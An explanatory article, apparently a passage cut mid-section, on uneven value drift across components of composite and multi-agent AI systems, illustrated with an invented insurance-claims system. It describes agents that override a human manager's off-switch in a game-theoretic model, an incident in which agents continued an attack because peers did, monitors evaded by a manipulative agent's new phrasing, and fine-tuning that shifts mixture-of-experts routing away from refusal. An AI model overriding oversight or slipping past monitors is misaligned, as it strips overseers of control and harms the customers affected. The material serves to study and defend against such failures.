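# Uneven value drift among the parts of composite and multi-agent AI systems

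## Composite AI systems and how their parts come to differ

A composite AI system combines several parts, or components, that can be changed separately, to do one job. A component may be a language model, a prompt, a memory, a software tool or a program that monitors the rest. *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ChatGPT, in which a language model works with an image generator and a web browser plugin behind one chat window.

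The owners and suppliers of a composite AI system update its components at different times, and some components also change as people use them. Uneven value drift occurs when these changes cause the priorities shown in the components' choices to shift at different speeds or in different directions. The system may then stop pursuing its system-level goal, which is what its builders want it to achieve, including the limits it has to respect.

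A composite system can fail from the first day even when each of its parts works correctly. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4, working with the image generator DALL·E, for three pictures of a cat growing angrier. In both runs they present, GPT-4 wrote captions describing rising anger and DALL·E drew each caption accurately, but in one run the pictures showed no clear progression. Checking each model against its own instructions would have missed this problem.

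### How the parts fit together

The simplest arrangement is a fixed pipeline, in which every request passes through the same steps. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, describes a typical pipeline with five steps: running a safety check, classifying what the user wants, rewriting the query, generating an answer from retrieved documents, and formatting the answer. Each step is a separate call to a language model and needs validating again when the model changes.

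Other systems use agents. A report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), defines an agent as a language model that plans, acts and observes the outcome in a loop, together with the software that runs the loop and connects the model to tools. An orchestrator is the agent or program that splits a task, assigns the pieces to other agents, called subagents, and combines the results. An earlier report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), points out that subagents generally cannot see the whole task, so they have little chance of noticing that their instructions no longer match what the user asked for.

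Agents can also work as peers, with no orchestrator. Some groups of peers share one goal and exchange messages constantly. In others, each agent has a standing job, such as personnel, finance or IT support, and its goals suit its own department better than the organisation as a whole. The agents in these groups have different priorities by design, before any drift occurs.

A single model can be composite too. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each fragment of text to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Further training can change which experts handle which requests, but the owner sees only one model with one version number.

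Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected agents to each other. Coding tools that launch their own worker agents were the main exception. Where customer-facing systems did combine agents, one agent usually handed the request to the next, with only one active at a time. Much of the research on agents that talk to each other at length concerns systems that most of these companies had not yet built.

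### A claims system and what changes it

Suppose an insurer handles claims using an AI system with five components. An orchestrator receives each claim and manages the work. An assessor judges whether the policy covers the damage and how much to pay, using a model fine-tuned (trained further) on the insurer's past decisions. A customer-facing agent talks to the claimant. A shared memory holds notes on earlier claims, and a monitor reads the decisions and flags any that seem to break the rules. The system-level goal is to pay valid claims promptly, refuse invalid ones and deal honestly with customers.

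Real systems come close to this invented example. In July 2025 the insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia to handle spoiled-food claims of up to 500 Australian dollars. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents: a planner, one agent each for data security, coverage, weather, fraud and the payout amount, and an audit agent that summarises the others' decisions for a human, who decides on the payment.

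The invented system's components change on very different clocks:

| Component | What changes it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | A new model from the supplier; edits to its prompt | A year or more between models; any day for the prompt |
| Assessor | Retraining on newer claims; retirement of the model underneath | Whenever the insurer retrains, and at the latest when the supplier retires the base model |
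| Customer-facing agent | A new model; prompt edits; the conversation itself | Up to every new release; any day; within minutes |
| Shared memory | Every claim that adds a note | Continuously |
| Monitor | Deliberate replacement | Rarely |

Suppliers impose the most abrupt changes. *AI Assurance* puts the life of a hosted model at twelve to eighteen months. Consistent with that figure, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the version of Claude Opus 4.1 dated 5 August 2025 stopped working exactly a year later, after two months' notice. However, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o will have lasted more than two years when OpenAI shuts it down in January 2027. OpenAI's stated minimum notice is six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and perhaps only two weeks for previews. Anthropic's stated minimum is sixty days. An insurer that buys its orchestrator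 from one of these companies and its customer-facing agent from the other will find it hard to replace both at once.

The model behind a name can also change. Google offers stable names, which usually keep pointing to the same model, and a "latest" name, which switches to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. If the customer-facing agent uses the "latest" name, its model changes without anyone at the insurer editing anything.

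The assessor also depends on a supplier. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models when it shuts down their base models, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers can no longer start new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform. An insurer that built its assessor there could keep using it for a while but could not retrain it, and would eventually have to replace it.

Prompts are the easiest part to change. Banks keep formal inventories of their models and validate each one, but *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) notes that an edit to an orchestrator's prompt can change an agent's purpose without triggering any of these controls. A prompt's effect can also change without an edit, because a new model may interpret the same words differently. Changes to tools and to the protocols that connect them, which *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) lists alongside model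 upgrades, are easier to notice because they tend to cause errors and crashes.

Of the causes of drift, conversation acts over the shortest time. During a long exchange, an agent can lose track of its task or move towards the other party's view. These effects normally disappear when the conversation ends, but a shared memory can make them last. If the customer-facing agent writes "customer is trustworthy, skip receipts" in that memory after one friendly chat, every component that reads the note next month inherits the judgement. Safety rules can weaken in the same way, which researchers call constraint drift.

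Components may also work from different versions of information they should share. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) reports that validation of a multi-agent analytics platform found nothing to ensure that the agents used the same version of their definitions. One agent could use version 1 of a list of factory stations while another used version 2. In the claims system, the equivalent would be two components using different definitions of storm damage.

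### Drift, divergence and plain error

A component's expressed values are the priorities it shows in its choices and answers, whether or not it holds them internally. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured models' expressed values by asking them 550 questions on eleven topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during training. They collected five answers to each question and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. They defined a model's value on a topic as the average probability of each stance on that topic.

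Write $v_{i,t}$ for the average probability that component $i$ takes a given stance at time $t$. Drift magnitude, in the sense of Bhatia and colleagues, is the change between two dates, $M_i = v_{i,t'} - v_{i,t}$. A system with several parts needs one more quantity, the value divergence between components $i$ and $j$ at a given moment, $D_{ij,t} = v_{i,t} - v_{j,t}$. A simple identity connects the two:

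$$D_{ij,t'} = D_{ij,t} + M_i - M_j$$

The gap between two components today is their original gap plus the difference between their drifts. Suppose that in January the assessor and the customer-facing agent both favour paying 70% of small claims with incomplete evidence. By June, after a retraining and a model update, the assessor favours paying 50% and the customer-facing agent 75%. The gap has grown from zero to 25 percentage points, and the customer-facing agent gives customers reassurances that the assessor then contradicts. If both components had fallen to 50%, the system would have become stricter, but they would still agree.

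The formula counts every change, including those a developer wanted. Value drift in a running system means only unintended change, and uneven drift means that such change differs in speed or direction between components. If the insurer deliberately made the assessor stricter, the assessor did not drift, but the divergence is just as large and confuses customers just as much.

Value drift is a change in priorities, which is different from a loss of accuracy. An assessor's values have drifted if it starts to resolve every doubt against the customer, even if it still reads each repair bill correctly. Misreading a $400 bill as $4,000 is an error of accuracy. Engineers already track two other kinds of drift, for which *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) gives the standard formulas. In data drift the inputs change, $P_{\text{prod}}(x) \neq P_{\text{train}}(x)$, as when a flood brings in claims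 of a kind the assessor rarely saw in training. In concept drift the right answer for the same input changes, $P_{\text{prod}}(y \mid x) \neq P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)$, as when the insurer rewrites its policy. Both can make the assessor less accurate without changing its priorities.

Components built from the same base model can also come to differ. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same small Llama 3 model on two public datasets. On immigration, one dataset raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and the model came close to its peak neutrality within the first 9% of training. The other dataset barely changed the probability of a neutral answer and raised that of a supportive answer by 0.15. Across their fine-tuned models, scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning did not fall. An insurer that checked only such scores could fine-tune two components from one base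 model and not notice that they now take different stances.

The two are harder to tell apart in practice than their definitions suggest. *RADE* (2026) proposes comparing successive versions of a system by the share of requests for which they choose a different type of outcome, such as answering or escalating to a human. If 3% of test claims change from "pay" to "escalate", someone should review those claims, but the figure alone doesn't show whether the new version reads the evidence worse, reads it better or weighs it differently. The measure also doesn't detect when a refusal letter becomes misleading, because the outcome is still a refusal.

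### Why a part that stays still can cause trouble

Engineers met this problem before language models became common. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Google, called it the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" principle. A learned model mixes its inputs together, so changing one input can alter how much weight the model gives to all the others.

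Sculley and colleagues describe how an improvement can do damage. A model takes a slightly wrong signal from another system and learns to compensate. Then someone fixes the signal without telling anyone, and the compensation becomes a new error. In the claims system, suppose the assessor always estimated repairs 10% too low and the orchestrator's prompt told it to add 10%. A better assessor would then make the insurer overpay. They warn that such corrections can accumulate until improving any single component makes the whole system worse. One defence they suggest is to keep a frozen copy of a signal until someone has vetted the new version, though the copy may go stale.

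They were concerned with prediction quality and maintenance cost, and did not discuss values. They argued from experience, without experiments. But the mechanism also applies to any component whose usefulness depends on how another one behaves, and a monitor is the clearest case.

Suppose the insurer tuned its monitor on last year's transcripts, so that it recognises the phrases last year's customer-facing agent used to push people into low settlements. This year's agent may push just as hard in different words without triggering the monitor. In the identity above, the monitor's drift is zero and all of the agent's drift adds to the gap. Narayanan and Nagaraj face the same difficulty with a monitor that compares an agent's written reasoning with a recorded baseline. For the riskiest agents, the baseline is drawn from at least 500 samples. Once the supplier changes the model, the baseline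 describes an agent that is no longer running. Their design therefore checks for version changes automatically, and a change can alter the agent's approved status.

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues advise re-testing any agent that has received a software update. Sculley's principle implies that components reading the updated agent's output also need re-testing, even though they have not been changed.

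### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal results prove what follows from stated assumptions, but not whether a real system meets them. Training experiments change one component and measure the effect, which makes the cause fairly clear, but they often use small open models. Chance also affects training, so *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeats all five of its training paths with two more random seeds to check how much the results vary.

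In interaction experiments, researchers alter one agent and track how the others respond. These experiments can show that agents influence each other, but they usually involve short, artificial tasks. Simulations can cover much longer periods, but their results depend on the rules researchers give them. *Agent Drift* (2026), for instance, reports a median of 73 interactions before drift becomes detectable. This figure is a projection from 847 simulated workflows, so an insurer should not base its inspection schedule on it.

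Incident reports come from real use, but they are a skewed sample. Reid and colleagues observe that public databases record harms only once they become public, and that companies have reputational reasons not to disclose others. Nobody can calculate the rate of harm from such records. Tests of remedies show that a method works against the failure the testers set up, which may differ from the one that arises in use.

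Studies of any of these can either impose a divergence or observe drift. A researcher who replaces the assessor with a model trained to favour the insurer has imposed a divergence. The experiment can show how the other components respond and how much harm follows, but not how often an assessor would come to favour the insurer on its own. To learn that, researchers have to test the same components repeatedly on a probe set, a fixed collection of test inputs, over months of ordinary use. Most studies impose the difference because doing so is quicker and cheaper.

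Suppliers' schedules for retiring models make it even harder to find which update altered a system. The most direct method is a version swap test, which restores one component's earlier version at a time to see which one brings back the old behaviour. A component can't be tested this way once its supplier has retired the earlier version. Anthropic lists the loss of models for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of its retirements, and says it hopes to make past models available again at some point.

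## Formal results on whether a system of parts can hold one goal

Economists and philosophers studied whether a group can act on one consistent goal decades before anyone built systems from several language models. Their theorems concern citizens, business partners and judges. Applying them to an orchestrator and its subagents requires extra assumptions, some of which language models violate. The theorists also assumed a difference between members, or a change in one of them, and derived the consequences, rather than observing drift as it happened.

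### A group goal as a weighted sum

The oldest result comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It rests on three assumptions, which Greaves restates in modern form in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. First, each member's ranking of risky prospects follows expected utility theory, meaning that each outcome has a numerical utility for that member, who prefers the prospect with the higher probability-weighted average utility. Second, the group's ranking has the same form. Third, under the Pareto condition, if every member finds one prospect at least as good as another, so does the group, and if any member also strictly prefers it, the group does too.

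From these it follows that the group's utility for an outcome $x$ is a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

$$U(x) = w_1u_1(x) + w_2u_2(x) + \dots + w_nu_n(x)$$

Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, but later authors found sound ones, and *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) adds another.

Take the insurer's claims system and a customer who has lost a receipt. For each component, subtract the utility of refusing the claim from the utility of paying it, so that a positive number favours payment. The weights and scores here are invented:

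| Component | Weight | Score before drift | Score after the assessor drifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | 0.5 | −2 | −5 |
| Customer-facing agent | 0.3 | 6 | 6 |
| Orchestrator | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole system | | 1.0 | −0.5 |

The assessor drifted by 3 points. Its weight is 0.5, so the system drifted by 1.5 points, which was enough to turn a payment into a refusal. The same drift in the orchestrator would have moved the system by only 0.6 points, and the customer would still have received the money.

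This arithmetic assumes that the weights stay fixed while the assessor drifts. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't guarantee that, because it shows only that some set of weights fits the rankings at one moment. After the assessor drifts, the new rankings may fit different weights, unless the builders have written the weights into the system.

The scale of each component's scores is also arbitrary. Greaves explains that multiplying a member's utilities by a positive number doesn't change what that member prefers, so a weight means nothing until someone chooses the scale. For the same reason, *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that a theorem of this kind cannot guarantee equal weights. If a retrained assessor starts calling every doubtful claim "extremely" doubtful, its priorities may have become stronger, or only its language may have. An orchestrator that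 takes the wording at face value gives the assessor more influence in either case.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that when a group nearly satisfies the Pareto condition, a weighted sum nearly describes its goal. The other assumptions are harder to defend for language models. A model may rank two options differently when someone rewords the question, in which case no single set of utilities describes it. Some preferences of the whole system also cannot be split among its components. Wang and colleagues give the example of a preference for a visible progression across three cat pictures.

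A coherent goal can also be the wrong one. If all three components drifted 3 points towards refusal, the system would move by the full 3 points and coherently refuse claims that the insurer wants it to pay. The Pareto condition requires a group to follow its members when they all agree, but the insurer has no such duty to its components and would want the system not to follow their shared drift.

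*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that Harsanyi's theorem also assumes the members agree on one set of probabilities, and that it fails when they use their own. Components of an AI system often disagree about facts because they have different training and see different parts of a case.

### When influence follows prediction

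Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what replaces Harsanyi's formula when beliefs differ. In his model, two owners with different utilities and beliefs build a machine together. Before switching it on, they choose its policy, the rule that determines its action after every possible history of observations. They want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for the other, as each judges by their own beliefs.

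Critch proved that such a policy must use each owner's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that owner. It must also change the owners' weights as observations come in, multiplying each weight by the probability that the owner had given to what the machine then observed. After an observation $o$, owner 1's share of the total weight is

$$w_1' = \frac{w_1P_1(o)}{w_1P_1(o) + w_2P_2(o)}$$

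Suppose the weights start equal, and the machine observes something to which owner 1 gave a probability of 0.8 and owner 2 a probability of 0.2. Owner 1's weight becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

and owner 2's falls to 0.2. A second observation of the same kind would take owner 1 to 0.94. Neither owner's values have changed at all. If both had given the observation the same probability, the weights would have stayed at 0.5, and Harsanyi's fixed-weight formula would still apply.

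The rule has the form of Bayes' rule, which normally governs beliefs, because of an equivalence used in the proof. Maximising the weighted sum of the two owners' expected utilities is the same problem as acting well in an imaginary world where a hidden coin toss decides whether things work as owner 1 thinks or as owner 2 thinks, and where the machine should serve whichever owner is right. In that world, any evidence about who is right is also evidence about whom to serve.

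Critch illustrates the result with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Half a cake is worth 20 to each of them, and a whole cake is worth 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 they would get from sharing. No fixed weighting of Alice's and Bob's interests can produce this policy. With more than two-thirds of the weight on Alice, the robot always gives her the cake. With less than one-third, it always gives Bob the cake, and in between, it always splits the cake in half. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, say that the colour matters to neither of them except as a way to settle a bet.

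Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent of this kind. It moved around a grid representing a frozen lake, with a different goal square for each of two owners. Owner 1 believed that every move would succeed, and owner 2 believed that one move in five would fail because of the ice. When every move succeeded, the agent first headed for owner 2's goal, but by the ninth frame, after eight successes in a row, it had turned towards owner 1's. When the ice was slippery, the first move failed. Owner 1 had considered that impossible, so owner 1's weight immediately dropped to zero.

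Desai and colleagues also estimated, at each step, how much reward the losing owner still expected. The estimate for owner 2 fell sharply while the agent was turning away from that owner's goal. They suggest that an owner in this position might be tempted to end the cooperation, even after agreeing to the policy at the start.

In the claims system, the customer-facing agent might assign a probability of 0.8 to a customer sending a promised receipt, while the assessor assigns 0.2. If the receipt arrives, an orchestrator that followed Critch's rule would multiply the ratio of the customer-facing agent's weight to the assessor's by four, raising it from 0.6 to 2.4 with the earlier weights of 0.3 and 0.5. The orchestrator would then pay more readily even on questions unrelated to receipts. The system as a whole would behave differently even though, in the terms of the earlier identity, both drifts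 are zero and the gap between the two components is unchanged.

However, Critch's theorem is about owners, who have to agree before they will build anything, and components don't need to be persuaded. Greaves reports an argument by the economists Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people's tastes deserve a deference that their factual beliefs do not. The argument applies even more strongly to components. The insurer can take its forecasts from whichever component forecasts best without changing the weights it set on its priorities. This is difficult in practice because a subagent's message usually mixes a forecast with a recommendation, and an orchestrator that learns to trust the sender may come to trust both.

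The mathematics also requires each party to have definite probabilities and to know the other's. Language models do not reliably report such probabilities, and a subagent rarely knows what the others expect. Critch lists other gaps, including that owners may gain by misreporting their beliefs. Pareto optimality is also a weak standard, because a policy that serves one owner and ignores the other satisfies it.

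### Consistent checkers with an inconsistent verdict

Many systems combine yes-or-no judgements, which raises separate problems. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) starts from a problem that legal scholars had found in courts with several judges. A defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only that the contract was valid, and the third accepts only that the defendant broke it. Two of the three judges accept each point, but only one finds the defendant liable. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

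In one example, three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. A majority accepts each of three premises: that the danger is serious, that the device would work, and that everyone can bear the loss. Yet all three employees vote against the sacrifice, because each rejects a different premise.

Suppose the insurer replaces its assessor with three checkers, A, B and C. Each decides whether the policy covers the damage and whether the evidence is adequate, and votes to pay only if both answers are yes. For one type of claim, A always answers yes to both questions. C always accepts the evidence but says the policy doesn't cover the damage. B agrees with A at first, then becomes stricter about evidence in April and about coverage in June.

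| | B's answers on coverage and evidence | B's own verdict | Majority on coverage | Majority on evidence | Majority of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Yes, yes | Pay | Yes | Yes | Pay |
| April | Yes, no | Refuse | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| June | No, no | Refuse | No | Yes | Refuse |

In April, the majorities contradict each other, even though every checker is consistent. The group accepts that the policy covers the damage and that the evidence is adequate, but it refuses to pay. A customer-facing agent that drew on all three majorities would have to write a self-contradictory letter.

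When B's drift affects the customer depends on how the insurer counts the votes. If it counts the checkers' verdicts, the outcome changes in April. If it takes a majority on each question and derives the verdict from those majorities, the system keeps paying until June. B's own verdict doesn't change in June, so an engineer who recorded only the checkers' verdicts would see no change in the month the system started to refuse.

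List and Pettit proved that majority voting is not the only culprit. They considered any rule that turns individual judgements on connected questions into a group judgement, and asked it to meet three conditions:

- It accepts every combination of consistent individual views.
- It treats all voters alike.
- It treats all questions alike, so that the same pattern of votes always gives the same group answer.

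No rule that meets all three always gives a group view that is consistent, settles every question and includes everything that follows from it.

Designers can avoid this problem by giving up one of these demands. They can derive the verdict from the majority answers to the other questions, which treats those questions as more basic. They can give an orchestrator the final word, but then the system no longer treats all voters alike, and the orchestrator's drift becomes the system's drift. They can also leave some questions unsettled. With three connected questions, accepting only answers that have more than two-thirds support rules out contradictions, but three checkers would then have to be unanimous.

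Majority voting also works when the voters can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who answer yes stand on one side of all those who answer no. With an odd number of voters, the group's answers then match those of the middle voter. The three checkers fit this pattern in January and June, but not in April, when B had changed its answer to only one of the two questions. A partly drifted checker can therefore cause a contradiction that disappears once it has drifted further.

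List and Pettit assume that voters never contradict themselves, but language models sometimes do. This strengthens the warning, since the problem arises even with consistent voters. A checker may also judge the same claim differently on two occasions, so a single changed verdict is weak evidence of drift. It is less safe to assume that only one checker drifts. If all three use the same base model, a supplier's update may shift them together. Their majority verdicts could then remain consistent but all be wrong, and the vote would give no protection.

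### Agents that wait alone and act together

A corrigible agent lets people oversee it, change it or switch it off. For a builder worried about drift, this is the most useful property a component can have, because people can then correct whatever else has gone wrong. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) found in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that a group of corrigible agents may not itself be corrigible.

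They start with one agent that can act, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. Acting is worth $u$ to both the agent and the human, and switching off is worth 0. The agent is unsure what $u$ is. The human knows, but makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

$$\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{e^{u/\beta}+1}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more erratic human. The agent is corrigible if it expects at least as much from waiting as from acting or switching off. When its belief about $u$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this holds exactly when

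$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

An agent gains from asking the human when it is uncertain, but if it is confident or the human is erratic, it does better by its own estimate if it doesn't ask. When $\sigma$ and $\beta$ both equal 1, the agent asks as long as its estimate lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

Agrawal and colleagues call an agent in a group individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others have switched off. Their definition of a corrigible group uses Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices where no agent would gain by changing only its own. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, waiting is at least as good for each agent as its alternatives. They count only equilibria in which agents don't randomise.

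Their example has two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager who can stop either. Each agent estimates its own campaign at 0.48 and the other's at −0.48, with $\sigma$ and $\beta$ equal to 1. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the joint value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. In the table of expected payoffs, agent 1's comes first:

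| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If one agent had scrapped its campaign, the other would wait, because it would expect 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. If both are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. This lowers agent 1's expected payoff to −0.10, but agent 1 would get −0.18 if it went back to waiting, so it doesn't switch. In the only equilibrium, both agents override the manager by launching, although each expects far less than if both waited.

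The agents do this because waiting lets the manager choose to run only the other campaign, which each agent expects would lose money. Neither wants to avoid oversight for its own sake.

Whether individually corrigible agents form a corrigible group depends on how their actions combine. If the joint value is the sum of the two campaigns' values, the other agent's contribution cancels out of every comparison, and the group is always corrigible. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any number of agents, but show that the result is fragile. If running both campaigns adds a bonus of 0.15, an agent with an estimate of 0.4 reasons as if its estimate were 0.55, which is over the limit of 0.5.

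More generally, when one agent launches, another will wait only if its own *marginal contribution* passes the single-agent test. In the example, if agent 1 also launches, the outcome changes by 0.4 times the difference between the campaigns. Agent 1 expects this change to be worth 0.384, which is above the limit of 0.16, so it does not wait.

Testing an agent on its own can't detect drift in its opinion of the other agent, because that opinion doesn't enter the test. If agent 1 keeps its estimate of 0.48 for its own campaign, the formula implies that it must put agent 2's campaign between 0.08 and 0.88 to be willing to wait while agent 2 launches. Its estimate of agent 2's campaign could slide from 0.3 to −0.48 without changing the result of any test of agent 1 on its own.

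In this example, agents with an estimate of 0.48 only just pass the individual test. But Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with many other ways of combining values, so the narrow margin does not explain the failure. An earlier version of the paper gives a case with wide margins. Two countries' cyber-defence agents each receive 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. Both outcomes are equilibria, and each agent acts if it expects the other to.

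Other work suggests that corrigibility depends heavily on the setting. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, found particular cases where designers can make several agents corrigible by giving them suitable beliefs about the game and the human. But *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* argues that even a single agent of a closely related kind can stop being corrigible if the game repeats, the human is not fully rational or feedback has a cost.

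For language models, the weakest assumption is that agents wait because they have calculated that asking is worthwhile. A language model's willingness to ask comes largely from its training and instructions. The formal model also assumes that both agents choose at the same moment, with fixed beliefs and no messages between them, whereas real agents often work in sequence and communicate. Finally, it assumes that every agent can override the manager, but an insurer can remove that power by requiring a human signature before any payment leaves the bank.

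*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) cites the off-switch result alongside a related failure in practice, in which OpenAI's agents justified continuing an attack by noting that their peers were doing it. But those agents were following others, while the advertising agents act to prevent an unwanted outcome. The incident supports the general conclusion that testing agents one at a time is not enough, but it does not confirm the mechanism in the game.

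### How far one agent's shift travels

None of the four results describes agents that change each other's views. The simplest model of that comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who in 1974 described how a committee could reach agreement by pooling its members' opinions. Lecture notes from MIT (2022) give the usual form. In each round, every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' opinions, using weights that never change:

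$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j(t), \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1$$

Suppose three agents handle a claim in sequence. The assessor writes an opinion, the orchestrator reads it and drafts a decision, and the customer-facing agent reads the draft and writes to the customer. The orchestrator and the customer-facing agent each have a susceptibility of 0.6, so each shifts by 0.6 points for every point that the agent it reads shifts. If the assessor becomes 5 points stricter, the orchestrator becomes 5 × 0.6 = 3 points stricter and the customer-facing agent becomes 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 points stricter.

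Replacing the customer-facing agent with one whose susceptibility is 0.3 cuts the final shift to 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. Replacing the orchestrator with such an agent instead would reduce the shift in the customer's letter by the same amount and halve the shift in the draft decision. Extra channels increase the shift. If the original customer-facing agent also read the assessor's opinion directly, with a weight of 0.3, its shift would rise from 1.8 to 1.8 + 1.5 = 3.3.

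These figures hold for a single pass. If the agents keep rereading each other and updating from their own latest opinions, as in DeGroot's model, the shift grows with every round. In the second round the orchestrator, which gives its own opinion a weight of 0.4, moves to 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. Because the assessor gives no weight to the other agents' opinions, both later agents eventually become the full 5 points stricter, although a customer-facing agent with a susceptibility of 0.3 takes longer. Low susceptibility therefore limits the shift in a system whose agents start every claim afresh, but only delays it in one whose agents carry their conclusions forward in a shared memory.

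The model's weights cannot be negative or add up to more than 1, so an agent never exaggerates what it reads or reacts against it, but a language model can do both. A language model may also ignore a mild hint and fully adopt a firm statement, so its response to a 5-point shift is a poor guide to its response to a 1-point shift. And because it reads text, a small change of emphasis may be lost when another agent summarises that text. Susceptibility therefore needs to be measured for each agent, topic and size of shift, as in experiments that disturb one agent.

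Even where the model fits well, a small shift at the end of the chain can hide a large one at the start. After the replacement, someone who reads only the letters to customers sees a change of 0.9 points, although the assessor is 5 points stricter than before. Any component that reads the assessor's notes directly, such as the shared memory, receives the full 5-point shift before the later agents reduce it.

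## Training experiments in which one part of a system changes

Unlike the formal results, training experiments show what a change in one part does in real models. In every experiment below, researchers made the changes deliberately, mostly to open-weight models, but the training often altered behaviour it was not meant to affect.

### Routing inside one model

The parts of a mixture-of-experts model are the hardest to see from outside. In each layer, the router gives every expert a score for the current fragment of text. A function called softmax converts the scores $r(x)$ into weights $p(x)$, which are positive and add up to 1. The layer runs only the $k$ experts with the largest weights and adds up their outputs $E_i(x)$ in proportion:

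$$h(x) = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} p_i(x)\,E_i(x), \qquad p(x) = \text{softmax}(r(x))$$

Llama 4 Scout runs one expert out of 16, and Qwen3-30B runs eight out of 128.

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs the two with the highest weights. For a certain harmful request, the weights are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, so experts 1 and 2 produce the output. After fine-tuning, the weights for the same request are 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10, so experts 2 and 3 produce it. If the model's refusals came from expert 1, the model no longer refuses this request, even if expert 1 hasn't changed.

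Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, set out to measure this. They started from earlier findings that harmful requests consistently activate particular experts, and that disabling those experts makes a model much less safe. They define safety routing drift for a harmful request $x$ as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, between the weights before and after fine-tuning:

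$$d(x) = \sum_i p_i^{\text{before}}(x)\,\ln\frac{p_i^{\text{before}}(x)}{p_i^{\text{after}}(x)}$$

In the example above, the drift is 0.28, and it would be zero if the weights had stayed the same. The formula doesn't directly measure whether a different expert runs. If the second and third experts had weights of 0.26 and 0.24 and fine-tuning swapped these weights, a different expert would run, but the drift would be only 0.0016.

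Kim and colleagues fine-tuned three models, once on ordinary instructions and answers and once on task data that included a small proportion of harmful examples. During training, they measured drift on a fixed list of harmful requests, along with a harmfulness score, the percentage of those requests that the model answered in a way an automated judge classed as unsafe. Drift and harmfulness rose under both kinds of training, but much more with the harmful examples. An insurer has no reason to train its assessor on anything harmful, so the rise under ordinary training is the more important result for it.

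Drift and harmfulness were strongly correlated, but this is weak evidence that one causes the other, because any two quantities that grow during training will be correlated. A better test is to hold the routing in place and see whether the harm still appears. Kim and colleagues did this with a method they call SafeMoE. Before fine-tuning, they record how the original model routes 100 harmful requests. During fine-tuning, they add a penalty equal to the average drift on those requests across all layers:

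$$\text{total loss} = \text{task loss} + \text{average safety routing drift}$$

Calculating the penalty at every step would be slow, so by default the method applies it once per pass through the training data. This adds about 2% to the training time.

On a task of summarising dialogues, OLMoE's harmfulness score was 0 before fine-tuning, 62.0 after it and 5.0 with the penalty. The penalty cost almost nothing in summary quality, which rose from 31.8 to 49.3 without it and to 48.9 with it. Other models gave similar results:

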